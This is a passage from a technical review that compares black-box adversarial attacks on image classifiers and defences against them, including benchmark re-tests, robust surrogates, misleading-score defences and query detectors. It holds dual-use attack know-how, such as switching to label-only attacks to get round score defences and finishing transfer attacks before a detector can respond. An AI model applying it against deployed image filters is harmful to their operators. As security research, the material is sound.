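The next table lists the strongest untargeted attack in each remaining category. The averages exclude the ResNet-50 or, for ensembles, all four convolutional networks.

| Category | Leader | Other models | Four transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input transformation | OPS | 90.4% | 94.8% |
| Changes to the surrogate | DRA | 85.8% | 82.0% |
| Trained generator | LTP | 73.0% | 78.9% |
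| New loss, mostly on intermediate features | BFA | 68.9% | 73.5% |
| Ensemble | Bayesian attack | 63.0% | 71.0% |

BFA (blackbox feature-driven attack) suppresses features that matter mainly to the surrogate and strengthens those more likely to matter to other networks. The seven generators are harder to compare with the other attacks. Three of them (ADA, GE-ADVGAN and DSVA) fooled VGG-16 far more often than ResNet-50, which suggests they were trained against a different surrogate.

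Wang, Ge and colleagues warn against ranking attacks across categories, because an attacker can use several kinds at once. Most attacks in the re-test, apart from the gradient-based ones, run on top of MI-FGSM. Replacing MI-FGSM with MEF might improve them, but the re-test did not include combinations.

The rankings within categories partly match those in BlackboxBench. DRA and the Bayesian attack top their groups in both, but PGN came first in BlackboxBench in the group MEF now leads. DRA's lead may depend on the large budget of 16/255, since Zheng and colleagues found that it weakens more than most attacks at small budgets.

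OPS's lead over SIA also holds up in the re-test, at 21 points on transformers, compared with 34 in the tests by Liang and colleagues. L2T's lead over SIA drops from 29 points to 5. The two groups used the same ε and number of iterations, but the only transformers they both tested were ViT and PiT. On those two, L2T's lead in the re-test is still under 9 points. The measured size of an advance therefore depends heavily on details that papers rarely treat as important.

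Reported results can depend on which weights the surrogate model uses. The widely used torchvision library has replaced its ResNet weights with ones trained with stronger data augmentation, which are harder to fool. Attacks on "ResNet-50" in two papers may therefore target different networks. Results can also depend on rounding. Some studies test adversarial images as arrays of decimal numbers, but a real attacker usually has to save an image file, which rounds every value to one of 256 levels.

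### Where the re-test has problems of its own

The re-test's figures do not support its conclusions about ensembles. Wang, Ge and colleagues write that methods which adapt the surrogates' weights, or otherwise regulate their gradients, outperform simple averaging. When the surrogates are excluded from the results, simple averaging succeeded on 52.2% of images. AdaEA made the largest gain, 0.4 points, reaching 52.6%. Two other adaptive methods reached about 51.5% each, and CWA only 43.2%.

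The Bayesian attack gained about 11 points over simple averaging by sampling variants of a surrogate instead of reweighting fixed networks. This agrees with BlackboxBench's finding that tuning the surrogate is the most promising approach.

The success rates also appear to include images that a target would have mislabelled without any attack, because the formula that Wang, Ge and colleagues give counts every altered image with a wrong label. On the adversarially trained model, I-FGSM scores 39.7% and MI-FGSM 40.6%, although the two differ by up to 21 points on the ordinary networks. Much of that 40% probably comes from the model's errors on clean images. Such errors raise every attack's average by a similar amount, so they do not affect the rankings much, but they make weak attacks look more effective than they are.

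Xiaosen Wang, the first author, helped invent several of the attacks in the re-test, including variance tuning, Admix and SIA. None of these ranks first in its category, and SIA ranks only sixth among the input transformations, so there is no sign of bias towards them.

### Targeted transfer attacks

For targeted attacks, Wang, Ge and colleagues raised the number of iterations to 300. They tested methods designed to produce a chosen label and some designed for untargeted attacks.

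| Attack | Original goal | All 13 models | Four transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2T | Untargeted | 56.6% | 73.7% |
| M3D | Targeted | 46.8% | 51.3% |
| SASD-WS | Targeted | 42.2% | 38.0% |
| Everywhere Attack | Targeted | 41.3% | 49.1% |
| Bayesian attack | Untargeted | 40.5% | 40.7% |
| CFM | Targeted | 37.7% | 42.4% |
| OPS | Untargeted | 37.7% | 23.2% |
| Logit attack | Targeted | 14.8% | 10.8% |

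The Everywhere Attack divides the image into small regions so that the perturbation promotes the chosen label across the whole image, whichever part a network relies on. Wang, Ge and colleagues name it the best targeted input transformation, but L2T's average is 15 points higher. In their own figures, the four input transformations designed for targeted attacks average 21% and the five untargeted ones 32%, which doesn't support their conclusion that targeted designs generally do better. CFM is a better example of the benefit of specialised methods, because it far outperforms the untargeted feature attacks in the same test.

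OPS reached the chosen label on 48% of images against the five defended models but only 23% against the ordinary transformers. On four of those five models, no other attack in the table exceeded 3%. A testing error seems more likely than an attack that works better on defended models, so OPS's targeted average is best ignored until someone repeats the experiment.

A simple ensemble that averaged the surrogates produced the chosen label on at least 98.9% of images for three of the four convolutional networks, but on only 0.6% for the transformers. RaPA was not in the re-test, so its reported lead of 11.7 to 17.5 points over earlier targeted methods still rests on the experiments by Su and colleagues.

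### Whether an improvement survives in combination

Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) introduced TA-Bench, a benchmark of more than 30 transfer attacks, in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*. They had noticed that papers often test a new method by adding it to plain I-FGSM, which is a weak baseline. The gain may vanish when the attacker already uses momentum and input transformations.

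They therefore first searched for the best combination of existing methods. They used 5,000 ImageNet images that all the targets labelled correctly, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and 100 iterations. They tested ten networks, made up of five convolutional networks, four transformers and MLP-Mixer, which uses neither convolution nor attention. Each network served in turn as the surrogate, with the others as targets.

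The best combination added uniform noise to the image, dropped random patches of the perturbation, resized and padded the image as DI-FGSM does, shifted it, and updated the result with a variant of momentum. Li and colleagues report the target models' accuracy under attack. Every clean image was classified correctly, so the success rate is 100% minus this accuracy.

| Combination | Average ASR |
|---|---|
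| Best combination | 57.58% |
| Same, with NI-FGSM's momentum | 57.55% |
| Same, with MI-FGSM's momentum | 57.54% |
| Best combination, plus scaled copies | 56.88% |
| Best combination, plus Admix | 55.89% |

The three kinds of momentum differ by 0.04 points, or about two images in 5,000. In the re-test by Wang, Ge and colleagues, NI-FGSM beat MI-FGSM by 1.7 points when each ran alone. Both results suggest that the choice of momentum hardly matters, although the variants' inventors presented them as separate advances.

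When Wang, Ge and colleagues added Admix to MI-FGSM, the average success rate rose from 38.3% to 56.6%. In TA-Bench, however, adding it to the best combination lowered the rate by 1.7 points.

One possible reason is that the other transformations already provide the variety that Admix adds. Another is that Admix had less computation than in its original form, which averages gradients over several altered copies of the image at each iteration. Li and colleagues allowed every method only one copy, and they note that averaging over more copies can improve every transformation of this kind. Some of Admix's apparent advantage over simpler methods may therefore come from the extra gradients.

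In TA-Bench, using more transformations generally made the attack stronger, except with scaling and Admix. This fits the success of L2T and OPS, which both combine many transformations. Li and colleagues also found that vision transformers were generally better surrogates than traditional convolutional networks for attacks that change the loss or the way gradients pass through the network. In the 2026 re-test, the strongest attack using a ViT surrogate, LL2S, averaged 73.6% on the other 12 models, compared with 85.8% for DRA using a ResNet-50. Because the two attacks work differently, this comparison does not show which type of surrogate is better.

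TA-Bench also prepares images using each target model's own procedure. The standard procedure for a ResNet-50, for example, resizes an image to 256 by 256 pixels and keeps the central 224 by 224. Many earlier studies skipped this preparation. Including it reduced the success rate of I-FGSM with a ResNet-50 surrogate from 13.8% to 12.2%. The attacker doesn't know these steps in advance, so a test that omits them overstates the threat, though only slightly in this case.

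Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks*, saw a similar shortage of direct comparisons between methods. They also objected that most studies measure only how often adversarial examples transfer, not how visible the changes are. Two perturbations with the same ε can look very different, as the bubble-like patterns in BlackboxBench's tests of IAA showed. A higher success rate may therefore come partly from more noticeable changes. The averages in TA-Bench and the 2026 re-test do not account for visibility.

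### Giving the older attack the same knowledge

A comparison between two attacks is unfair if one attacker knows more than the other, even when the settings are equal. Suya and colleagues reviewed 164 black-box attacks and sorted them by what the target returns and by the quality and quantity of the attacker's data. They then looked for papers in which the new attack gave the attacker more knowledge than the attacks it outperformed.

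Their main example is ODS-RGF, a score-based attack from 2020. It estimates the target's gradient from a set of directions, as PRGF does, but takes those directions from varied gradients of four surrogate models. Its inventors had compared it with Square Attack, which used no surrogate, and found that ODS-RGF needed about half as many queries.

Suya and colleagues combined Square Attack with the same four surrogates in a simple method they call Hybrid-Square. They computed transfer attacks on the surrogates, tried them on the target, and ran the ordinary Square Attack only on the images for which the transfer attack failed.

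| Attack | Surrogates | ASR | AQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | None | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | Four | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Hybrid-Square | Four | 100% | 117 |

Hybrid-Square needed less than a tenth of ODS-RGF's queries and succeeded on more images, so the claim that ODS-RGF had advanced the state of the art was wrong for an attacker with these surrogates. Suya and colleagues had also published the idea of starting a query attack from a transfer attack before ODS-RGF appeared.

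The figures also show where the savings came from. Suppose every transfer attempt costs one query, and the images that fail to transfer then need Square Attack's usual average. If p is the share of such images, then

$$1 + 2{,}317\,p \approx 117, \qquad p \approx 0.05.$$

About 95% of images would have needed no search. The true share of transfer failures may be below 5%, because images that resist transfer are probably harder for Square Attack too. ODS-RGF used its surrogates to guide a long search, although a transfer attack run to completion would usually have succeeded at once.

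A study of an attack that combines surrogates with queries should compare it with a transfer attack followed by the best search without a surrogate. Otherwise, the study can't show that the attack's way of combining them helps. PRGF, Subspace Attack and TREMBA all looked strong against attacks without surrogates, but that comparison doesn't show whether they improve on this simpler combination. *TransferBench* similarly argues that earlier tests of ensemble attacks that use a few queries had not checked whether the queries were necessary.

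Hybrid-Square's advantage also depends on its surrogates, which suited the target well. Without that match, p would rise towards 1 and the advantage would disappear. Suya and colleagues cite earlier work showing that transfer success falls considerably when the surrogate's training data overlaps less with the target's. They found no transfer attack designed for an attacker with plenty of data that only partly resembles the target's, although anyone who can download images from the internet is in that position.

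### More information, worse results

Only one of the 164 attacks was designed for a classifier that returns the scores of its top few labels. It is the adapted version of NES by Ilyas and colleagues, which starts from an image of the target class.

Suya and colleagues adapted Square Attack in the same way. The attacker tries to bring the image closer to the original while keeping the chosen label as the top prediction, and makes the next move only when that label's score is high enough. A fixed score threshold did not work, so they halved the threshold whenever 10 attempts in a row failed to produce a usefully smaller perturbation.

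The re-test compared targeted attacks, limited to 100,000 queries, against a target that returned only its top label and that label's score. The adapted Square Attack clearly beat NES as the number of queries grew, reaching a success rate of over 30%. But the sign flip attack (SFA), which ignores the score and uses only the label, did better over most of the query range.

Seeing scores cannot make the best possible attack weaker, because an attacker can always ignore them. The result therefore shows that attackers have not yet learned to use this extra information. Papers that propose an attack for top-k scores should compare it with label-only attacks, and for now an attacker facing a commercial service that returns a few scores may do best with a label-only method. When the target returns all its scores, success is nearly certain within 10,000 queries, compared with about 20% for the best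 label-only attack, so partial scores ought to help attackers much more than they do with current methods.

### Comparing by running time

The main resource a transfer attack uses is computation on the attacker's own machine. Most papers try to equalise this computation by giving every attack the same number of iterations, but an iteration that averages gradients over 20 altered copies of an image takes far longer than one that computes a single gradient. If an attack takes c seconds per iteration and its success rate after n iterations is A(n), then its success rate after t seconds is A(t/c).

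Suya and colleagues tested 11 attacks derived from I-FGSM, selected from a group of 20. The surrogates were a DenseNet-121, an Inception-v4, a ResNet-50 and a VGG-16. The attacks tried to make the main target, a DenseNet-201, assign a chosen label to each of 100 ImageNet images, with ε at 16/255. Each attack first ran for 100 iterations and then for 30 minutes per batch of five images.

MIDI-FGSM combines momentum with random resizing, while SMI-FGSM averages gradients from different regions of the image. MIDI-FGSM performed slightly worse when both attacks ran for 100 iterations, but better when both ran for the same amount of time, because each of its iterations took about half as long.

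Stopping MIDI-FGSM early also greatly understated its success rate. At 40 iterations, an earlier convention for targeted attacks, it succeeded on less than 20% of images. With enough iterations, it reached nearly 80%, in less time than Admix needed for 40 iterations. The test used only 100 images, so a difference of a few points between attacks means little, but a fourfold increase is far too large to be due to sampling error.

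Longer runs don't help every attack, and the attacker has no reliable way of knowing when to stop. Fooling all the surrogates is a poor signal, because the perturbation usually did so almost immediately, long before its success on the target peaked. The surrogates' loss was also a poor signal. In one targeted attack, it kept improving after success on the target had levelled off. In an untargeted attack on an adversarially trained model, success peaked at around 10 iterations while the surrogates' loss kept rising.

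The rankings in the 2026 re-test could change if all methods had the same running time. Every method ranked above MI-FGSM in its gradient-based table computes more than one gradient per iteration, and OPS averages over many transformed copies. MI-FGSM could run many more iterations in the same time, though in BlackboxBench extra iterations helped it only with smaller steps. Wang, Ge and colleagues recommend that papers report how much computation each method uses, but their own tables do not include this.

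Running time can also change the ranking of query attacks. BayesOpt builds a statistical model of how the target responds to different perturbations and uses it to choose each query. The model grows with every query, which makes the attack slow and limits it to about 1,000 queries. RayS, by contrast, needs almost no local computation.

BayesOpt's inventors had not compared it with RayS, which had appeared at the same conference a year earlier. When Suya and colleagues ran both label-only attacks on an Inception-v3 model, BayesOpt succeeded more often at low query counts, but RayS succeeded far more often within the same running time. An attacker who pays for each query or fears detection might choose BayesOpt, while one with unlimited access to the model would choose RayS. None of Suya and colleagues' targeted attacks with BayesOpt succeeded within its query limit.

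When the target returned all its scores, BayesOpt lost to Square Attack on both measures. Square Attack's first query, which only adds random stripes to the image, fooled the network on about 35% of images. So many easy images can make almost any attack look efficient. Suya and colleagues also tried a second Bayesian attack whose paper reported better results, but its published code ran extremely slowly and failed, and its inventors did not answer the team's questions.

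### What published figures alone can establish

Re-running attacks takes time and working code, so some reviews compare the figures in the original papers instead. *Back in Black* (Mahmood, Rathbun and colleagues, 2021) did this for 20 attacks, most from 2019 and 2020. It collected results on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and developed a mathematical framework for deciding which results are comparable.

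The framework specifies the conditions behind each success rate, which for an ordinary attack include what the attacker knows, whether the attack is targeted, which norm limits the perturbation and how large ε is. Two success rates can be compared only if these conditions match. Mahmood and colleagues therefore label each attack in their plot of ImageNet query counts by date as targeted or untargeted and as ℓ2 or ℓ∞. Without these labels, the plot would seem to show a steady fall in query counts, even where a later attack had an easier task.

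Seven of the attacks use scores, seven use only labels and three are transfer attacks. Mahmood and colleagues put the remaining three in a separate group because they don't limit the perturbation by the ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm. One changes as few pixels as possible, one replaces part of the image with a patch, and one recolours the image. Their success rates cannot be compared with those of the other 17 attacks because there is no common perturbation limit ε.

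This approach can show that a comparison is invalid, but it can't provide a valid one. If one paper uses ε = 0.05 and another 0.03, no formula can predict how the first paper's attack would perform at 0.03. The approach also can't detect errors in the original experiments or poor settings for older attacks. Suya and colleagues criticise both the survey and that of Bhambri and colleagues for drawing conclusions from incompatible tests. The framework was meant to reduce this problem, but only new experiments under common conditions can remove it.

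### How much of the progress survives

The long-term improvement in untargeted transfer attacks is real. With the same surrogate, ε and number of iterations, success on undefended transformers rose from 23% for MI-FGSM to 95% for OPS. A few methods account for most of this improvement. About half of the methods published after variance tuning or DEM fail to beat whichever of the two is in their category. No re-test has compared OPS or MEF with the older methods at equal running time, so it is unknown how much of the gain would remain with equal computation.

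Targeted transfer attacks have also improved, but the evidence is weaker. L2T produced the chosen label on 74% of images for the four transformers, compared with 11% for the logit attack, but this comparison comes from one re-test whose written conclusions sometimes contradict its figures.

When attacks are compared with equal knowledge, the general approach of combining surrogates with queries holds up better than the claims for particular methods. ODS-RGF lost its advantage, but the same surrogates cut Square Attack's queries by 95%. A well-matched surrogate is therefore extremely valuable, but elaborate ways of using it have not yet been shown to beat the simple one.

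The newest label-only attacks have not been independently re-tested. The review by Suya and colleagues stops in 2023 and the 2026 re-test covers only transfer attacks, so the evidence for the leads of DPAttack, ARS-OPT-S and GuidedRay still comes only from their inventors' own experiments. Many transfer methods lost their claimed advantage when others re-ran them, so these leads deserve less confidence than the results for RayS and Square Attack, which several independent groups have reproduced.

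## Tests against defended models

Most of the attacks so far were tested on undefended networks. A network's owner can defend it in four main ways. Adversarial training changes the network itself. Adding random noise to each incoming image makes the network's answers vary from one query to the next. Altering the scores misleads the attacker without changing the predicted label. Query detection flags runs of similar images so that the owner can block the sender.

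Each defence hinders a different set of attacks, as the next table shows.

| Defence | Score-based | Decision-based | Transfer | Surrogate-assisted query attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Fewer successes | Fewer successes | Fewer successes | Fewer successes |
| Noise on the input | More queries | More queries | Little effect | More queries |
| Altered scores | More queries | No effect | No effect | More queries, if it reads scores |
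| Query detection | Stops long attacks | Stops long attacks | No effect | Little effect if the first few queries succeed |

### What adversarial training removes

At each step of adversarial training, the defender runs a white-box attack such as PGD on the current network, then adjusts the parameters θ so that the network classifies the resulting images correctly. The training therefore looks for

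$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} J(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

This pushes the decision boundary away from the images. If the model correctly classifies every point within ε of an image, no attack can succeed on that image, however many queries the attacker makes.

Defenses usually lower a model's accuracy on clean images. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, compared ordinary networks with defended ones from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks defended models by their accuracy under strong attack. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the ordinary networks averaged 94.0% accuracy and the defended ones 87.7%. On ImageNet, the averages were 75.8% and 71.7%.

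### Recent attacks on the strongest ImageNet models

In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) ran more than a dozen untargeted black-box attacks on nine RobustBench models, using 5,000 ImageNet images and an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, about half the usual 0.03. Each transfer attack used one ordinary network as its surrogate, while TREMBA used four and BASES used ten.

The table gives the success rates on three targets: an ordinary ResNet-50, an adversarially trained ResNet-50, and Swin-L, a large transformer at the top of the leaderboard. The last row is AutoAttack, the white-box test that RobustBench uses.

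| Attack | What it uses | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Trained ResNet-50 | Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LGV | Surrogate only | 90.1% | 2.9% | 1.0% |
| TREMBA | Surrogates and scores | 89.6% | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| BASES | Surrogates and scores | 81.1% | 2.8% | 1.3% |
| SFA | Labels | 40% or less | 4.3% | 1.7% |
| Square Attack | Scores | Over 40% | 16.1% | 8.7% |
| AutoAttack | Parameters | – | 43.8% | 26.0% |

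The paper also gives 79% for Square Attack, but describes it in one place as the rate on the ordinary network and in another as a result from a test at 16/255.

Surrogate-based attacks do best on the ordinary network but almost always fail on the adversarially trained ones, where Square Attack, which uses no surrogate, is clearly ahead. Adversarial training leaves fewer adversarial examples to find, but the surrogate attacks also miss most of those that remain. A white-box attacker could still fool the adversarially trained ResNet-50 on 43.8% of images (the AutoAttack row). Square Attack's success rate is a little over a third of that, and LGV's is about a fifteenth.

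More queries or iterations helped BASES, TREMBA and LGV only slightly. In tests that evidently used a larger ε, since all the success rates were higher, doubling the queries raised the success rate on the trained ResNet-50 from 13.8% to 14.1% for BASES and from 32.7% to 37.8% for TREMBA. Using five times as many iterations raised LGV's success rate from 15.2% to 16.4%.

The training recipe mattered more than network size. Swin-L and three related models share a recipe that combines adversarial training with extensive pretraining and heavy data augmentation. Square Attack succeeded on 8.6% to 8.9% of images against each of the four, although the largest had more than twice as many parameters as the smallest.

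Models that rank high against white-box attacks usually resist black-box attacks too, but the model in second place on the leaderboard did much worse than its rank suggests. It mixes the outputs of a robust network and an ordinary one to recover some of the accuracy lost in adversarial training. Several transfer attacks and BASES succeeded against it more often than against networks with plain adversarial training. Djilani and colleagues suspect that the ordinary network causes this weakness, because it resembles the attackers' surrogates.

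### Matching the surrogate to the target

Attackers can download robust models from RobustBench and use them as surrogates. When Djilani and colleagues replaced the ordinary surrogates with robust ones, success rates against robust targets rose by about 6.5 points on average. On Swin-L, BASES's success rate rose from 1.3% to 12.6%, higher than Square Attack's 8.7% and almost half of AutoAttack's 26.0%. However, one of the new surrogates was a smaller Swin trained with the same recipe as the target, so an attacker without such a similar surrogate would probably gain less.

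Robust surrogates lowered success rates against the ordinary ResNet-50 by 35 percentage points on average, and BASES fell from 81.1% to 17.9%.

Fenaux and colleagues found the same pattern on a much larger scale. They tested nine transfer attacks on 181 models, with ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The next table shows how many percentage points each attack added to the error rate of defended targets. The defended surrogate is the model that ranked in the middle under AutoAttack. VNI-FGSM combines variance tuning with the momentum of NI-FGSM.

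| Attack | CIFAR-10, ordinary surrogate | CIFAR-10, defended surrogate | ImageNet, ordinary surrogate | ImageNet, defended surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPS | 4.6 | 10.1 | 3.7 | 6.8 |
| Admix | 4.3 | 15.6 | 2.2 | 7.6 |
| PGN | 3.7 | 16.0 | 1.9 | 7.7 |
| VNI-FGSM | 3.4 | 17.2 | 1.7 | 8.1 |
| LGV | 3.1 | 6.4 | 1.9 | 2.5 |

Earlier benchmarks used only ordinary surrogates. On CIFAR-10, the best attack with an ordinary surrogate added 4.6 points and the best with a defended surrogate added 17.2, so using only ordinary surrogates understates the threat to defended models by a factor of 3.73. Fenaux and colleagues give a factor of 2.15 for ImageNet, which is slightly below the ratio in the table because it comes from a game-theoretic calculation in which the owner sometimes deploys an undefended model.

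The best attack also depends on the surrogate. OPS leads with ordinary surrogates, as it did in the re-test by Wang, Ge and colleagues, but with defended surrogates the order of the top four attacks reverses on both datasets, and OPS comes last among them. Its lead in the earlier tests is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform against a defended model when the attacker chooses a good surrogate.

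LGV gains the least on ImageNet, probably because it trains the surrogate further at a high learning rate, which removes much of the effect of adversarial training. This extra training also makes LGV unusually versatile. Against ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, it added 89.5 points even when it started from the most robust surrogate, while no other attack added more than 27.

A surrogate needs to be defended, but its robustness under AutoAttack does not reliably predict how well it works. Fenaux and colleagues tested this by sorting the defended CIFAR-10 models by robustness, taking one from each tenth of the list and using each to attack the rest.

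*BlackboxBench* also included adversarially trained targets, which made up three of the eight ImageNet networks in its query tests and three of the 17 in its transfer tests. Zheng and colleagues found that adversarial examples transfer better between models trained in the same way, which they attribute to the models' sensitivity to the same spatial frequencies.

This fits the July 2026 study by Wang, Zheng and colleagues, in which the gradients of adversarially trained networks were more similar to one another than those of ordinary networks. So adversarial training leaves fewer weaknesses, but a larger share of them are common to many models. The study's protocol is stricter than most. It includes tests at 4/255 and uses only images that every model labels correctly, so a robust model's mistakes on clean images do not count as successful attacks.

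An attacker who needs a matching surrogate has to guess whether the target is defended, so the owner might benefit from keeping this secret. Fenaux and colleagues calculated how much this secrecy helps when both sides play optimally. If the attacker can choose among all nine attacks, the owner gains nothing on CIFAR-10 and 0.18 points on ImageNet. The benefit is small because the owner's best choice is nearly always a defended model, so the attacker can assume the target is defended.

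### Why noise costs queries and not successes

Random Noise Defense (RND) adds fresh Gaussian noise to every image before the network classifies it. Suppose an attacker wants to know whether a small change lowers the margin. Let s be the true difference between the two margins, and let each answer carry random error with standard deviation τ. If the attacker queries both images k times and averages, the error in the difference is τ√(2/k). It falls to the size of s when

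$$k = \frac{2\tau^2}{s^2}.$$

With s = 0.01 and τ = 0.03, k is 18, so a comparison takes 36 queries instead of two. Halving s quadruples the number of queries. But the noise does not move the underlying network's decision boundary, so the adversarial examples still exist and an attacker with enough queries can find them. Adversarial training, by contrast, removes many of the examples, and more queries cannot bring those back.

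When a test limits the number of queries, attacks that need more than the limit count as failures, so the two kinds of defence can look alike. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) compared several defences on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, with ε = 0.05 for ℓ∞ and a limit of only 1,000 queries. The table gives success rates for three attacks, then Square Attack's average number of queries, counting each failure as 1,000. "Noise on the scores" means random noise added to the logits. The next subsection explains the last three defences.

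| Defence | Bandits | SignHunter | Square Attack | Square Attack, average with failures | Clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 99.0% | 99.4% | 118 | – |
| Noise on the input (RND) | 41.5% | 66.5% | 80.5% | 339 | 1 point |
| Noise on the scores | 47.7% | 38.8% | 64.1% | 432 | 0.6 points |
| Random Logit Scaling | 25.1% | 21.1% | 47.3% | 570 | None |
| AAA | 38.1% | 32.1% | 43.4% | 602 | 0.1 points |
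| Gradient confusion | 28.1% | 14.5% | 30.7% | 696 | None |

Input noise hurts Bandits the most and Square Attack the least, as the formula suggests. Bandits compares images that differ by a tiny step, so s is small. Square Attack changes whole squares by up to twice the budget, so s is usually much larger.

Averaging queries over successful attacks alone would be badly misleading here, because for Square Attack that average falls from 112 on the undefended network to 11 under gradient confusion.

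Input noise should also slow decision-based attacks. HSJA and similar attacks send most of their queries close to the decision boundary, where a little noise is enough to change the label. The noise sometimes changes the label of a clean image near the boundary too, which is why the defence lowers accuracy.

### Scores that mislead

Other defences leave the network and the image alone and change only the scores that the user receives.

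*Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) introduces RLS, a defense that multiplies all the logits by a new random factor for each query. This keeps their order, so the predicted label never changes, but it makes the margin between the class probabilities unreliable. If a classifier has two classes whose logits differ by 2, and the factor is 1, the margin is 0.76. The attacker then makes progress by finding a change to the image that reduces the difference to 1.8. But if the factor for that query is 3, the margin rises to 0.99, and the attacker discards the change.

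AAA (Adversarial Attack on Attackers) uses no randomness. It divides the range of the margin into intervals. In its simplest form, it reverses the slope inside each interval, so the displayed margin rises when the true margin falls. An attacker who suspects this can look for increases in the displayed margin instead. In a later version, the displayed margin follows a wave that rises in some places and falls in others, and its inventors claimed that this version would also withstand attackers who adapt to it.

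Dashtbani and colleagues and Fu, Guo and Luo (2026, *Dashed Line Defense*) both tested an attack that switches between lowering and raising the displayed margin after a run of failures. In the tests by Fu and colleagues, this attack reduced the accuracy of a model protected by AAA to 41.5%, compared with 61.7% under an ordinary attack.

Dashed Line Defense (DLD) breaks the curve into short pieces so that neither direction is reliable. If the true margin lies a distance r above the start b of an interval of length τ, the defence displays one of two values,

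$$b + h\tau + (1-h)\,r \qquad\text{or}\qquad b + h\tau - h\,r,$$

where h is a constant between 0 and 1. Narrow bands of r alternate between the two formulas. Fu and colleagues illustrate the curve with τ = 8, h = 0.3 and bands a tenth of an interval wide. With those settings, an attacker who makes steady progress in the first interval would see the following.

| True margin | Displayed margin |
|---|---|
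| 5.2 | 0.84 |
| 4.4 | 5.48 |
| 3.6 | 1.32 |
| 3.0 | 4.50 |

The worst of these four images appears to be the best. An attacker who looked for increases instead would not do better, because the step from 4.4 to 3.6 appears as a fall. Fu and colleagues report that DLD beat both AAA and RND even under the strongest adaptive attack they tried.

Javeri and colleagues' defence, gradient confusion, calculates its false scores for each query. It works out how the true margin depends on the image, then looks for scores that keep the top label but whose apparent gradient points away from the true one. This requires access to the network's derivatives, whereas RLS and DLD need only its outputs. Gradient confusion also distorts the scores more than RLS or AAA. On ImageNet, the average change summed over all classes was 0.58 out of a possible 2, compared with 0.33 for RLS and 0.28 for AAA, so it suits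 users who need the label more than the confidence.

Gradient confusion was the strongest defence against five of the six attacks on CIFAR-10, but not on an ImageNet vision transformer, where Square Attack succeeded on 33.8% of images under gradient confusion and 26.7% under AAA.

Javeri and colleagues also tried two adaptive versions of Square Attack on the transformer, one that averages ten model outputs and one that reverses direction when it stops making progress. The better of the two succeeded on 40.5% of images under AAA, 36.2% under RLS and 30.1% under gradient confusion. The last figure understates the risk, because the unmodified attack had already reached 33.8%. Judged by the most successful attack against each defence, gradient confusion's lead over RLS could be as small as two points. They did not test DLD, so there is no direct comparison between the two newest defences.

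None of these defences protects against decision-based attacks, which ignore the scores and use only the predicted labels, and their designers acknowledge this. Dashtbani and colleagues state that RLS does not work against such attacks, and Fu and colleagues say that DLD neither helps nor harms. On an ImageNet ResNet-50 protected by RLS, Square Attack succeeded on 59.8% of images within 1,000 queries at ε = 0.05. With the same ε and query limit, DPAttack fooled an undefended ResNet-50 on 97.5% of images using labels alone, and RLS would not have changed any of those labels. The two tests used different images, but the difference in success rates is large. In untargeted ℓ∞ attacks, an attacker can therefore largely get around false scores by switching to a label-only method. False scores should protect better against targeted and ℓ2 attacks, where label-only methods still need thousands of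 queries.

### Detecting runs of similar queries

Score-based and decision-based attacks usually send hundreds of slightly different versions of one image, which ordinary users rarely do. Blacklight, a detector, stores fingerprints of small pieces of every image it receives and flags a new image that shares too many of them with an earlier one. It can also flag harmless images that resemble each other, such as consecutive frames from a security camera.

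*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) added a second stage to distinguish attacks from camera frames. Once the detector has collected at least 15 similar images, it examines how the score of the originally predicted class changes from one image to the next. Successive scores are correlated in an attack because each query depends on earlier answers, while the scores of camera frames should show no such pattern.

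They tested the detectors on the Boundary Attack, HSJA, a variant of HSJA designed to avoid detection, Square Attack and SimBA. In each test, they mixed the first 50 queries of an attack with 7,000 benign images, 2,000 of which were camera stills. The table gives averages over the five attacks.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, attack queries caught | CIFAR-10, false alarms | ImageNet, attack queries caught | ImageNet, false alarms |
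|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, recommended settings | 97% | 31% | 91% | 42% |
| Blacklight, tuned for accuracy | 67% | 0% | 54% | 0% |
| Two-stage detector | 100% | 0% | 100% | 6% |

The paper defines these rates in two incompatible ways. The table uses the more common definition, in which the false alarm rate is the share of innocent queries that the detector flags. By that definition, a 6% rate means about 420 false alarms from the 7,000 innocent images. There were only 50 attack queries, so roughly nine in ten alarms would be false. A service with fewer camera feeds should have a lower false alarm rate, but attacks would also make up a far smaller part of its traffic.

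Researchers disagree about whether detection can stop an attacker who knows about it. Several groups have published attacks that they say get past Blacklight, and Lee and colleagues demonstrate another. They report that their own two-stage detector withstands a well-known adaptive attack that had defeated earlier detectors. A similar claim was made for the wave version of AAA, which failed once other researchers designed attacks specifically for it. The two-stage detector has not yet been tested this way, so its detection rates are best taken as applying to attackers who do not adapt to it.

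Even a perfect detector of this type needs some queries before it can identify an attack. The two-stage detector identified attacks within 20 queries on average on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. A transfer attack sends only its final image, and BASES and MCG often finished within three queries on undefended networks. Detection can make long searches risky, but an attacker with a good surrogate may finish before there is any pattern to detect. Adversarial training is the defence that still works against such an attacker, though it works less well if the surrogate is also adversarially trained.

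## Tests on deployed vision systems

The target models described so far, defended or not, ran on the researchers' own computers. The researchers knew each model's labels and often its training data, and they could send queries for free, with no penalty for failed ones. Attackers of a commercial service or a social network's image filter lack these advantages. The system may preprocess images in unknown ways, return only a few scores or none, charge for each query, limit the query rate, or block the attacker's account.

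### Clarifai and Google Cloud Vision

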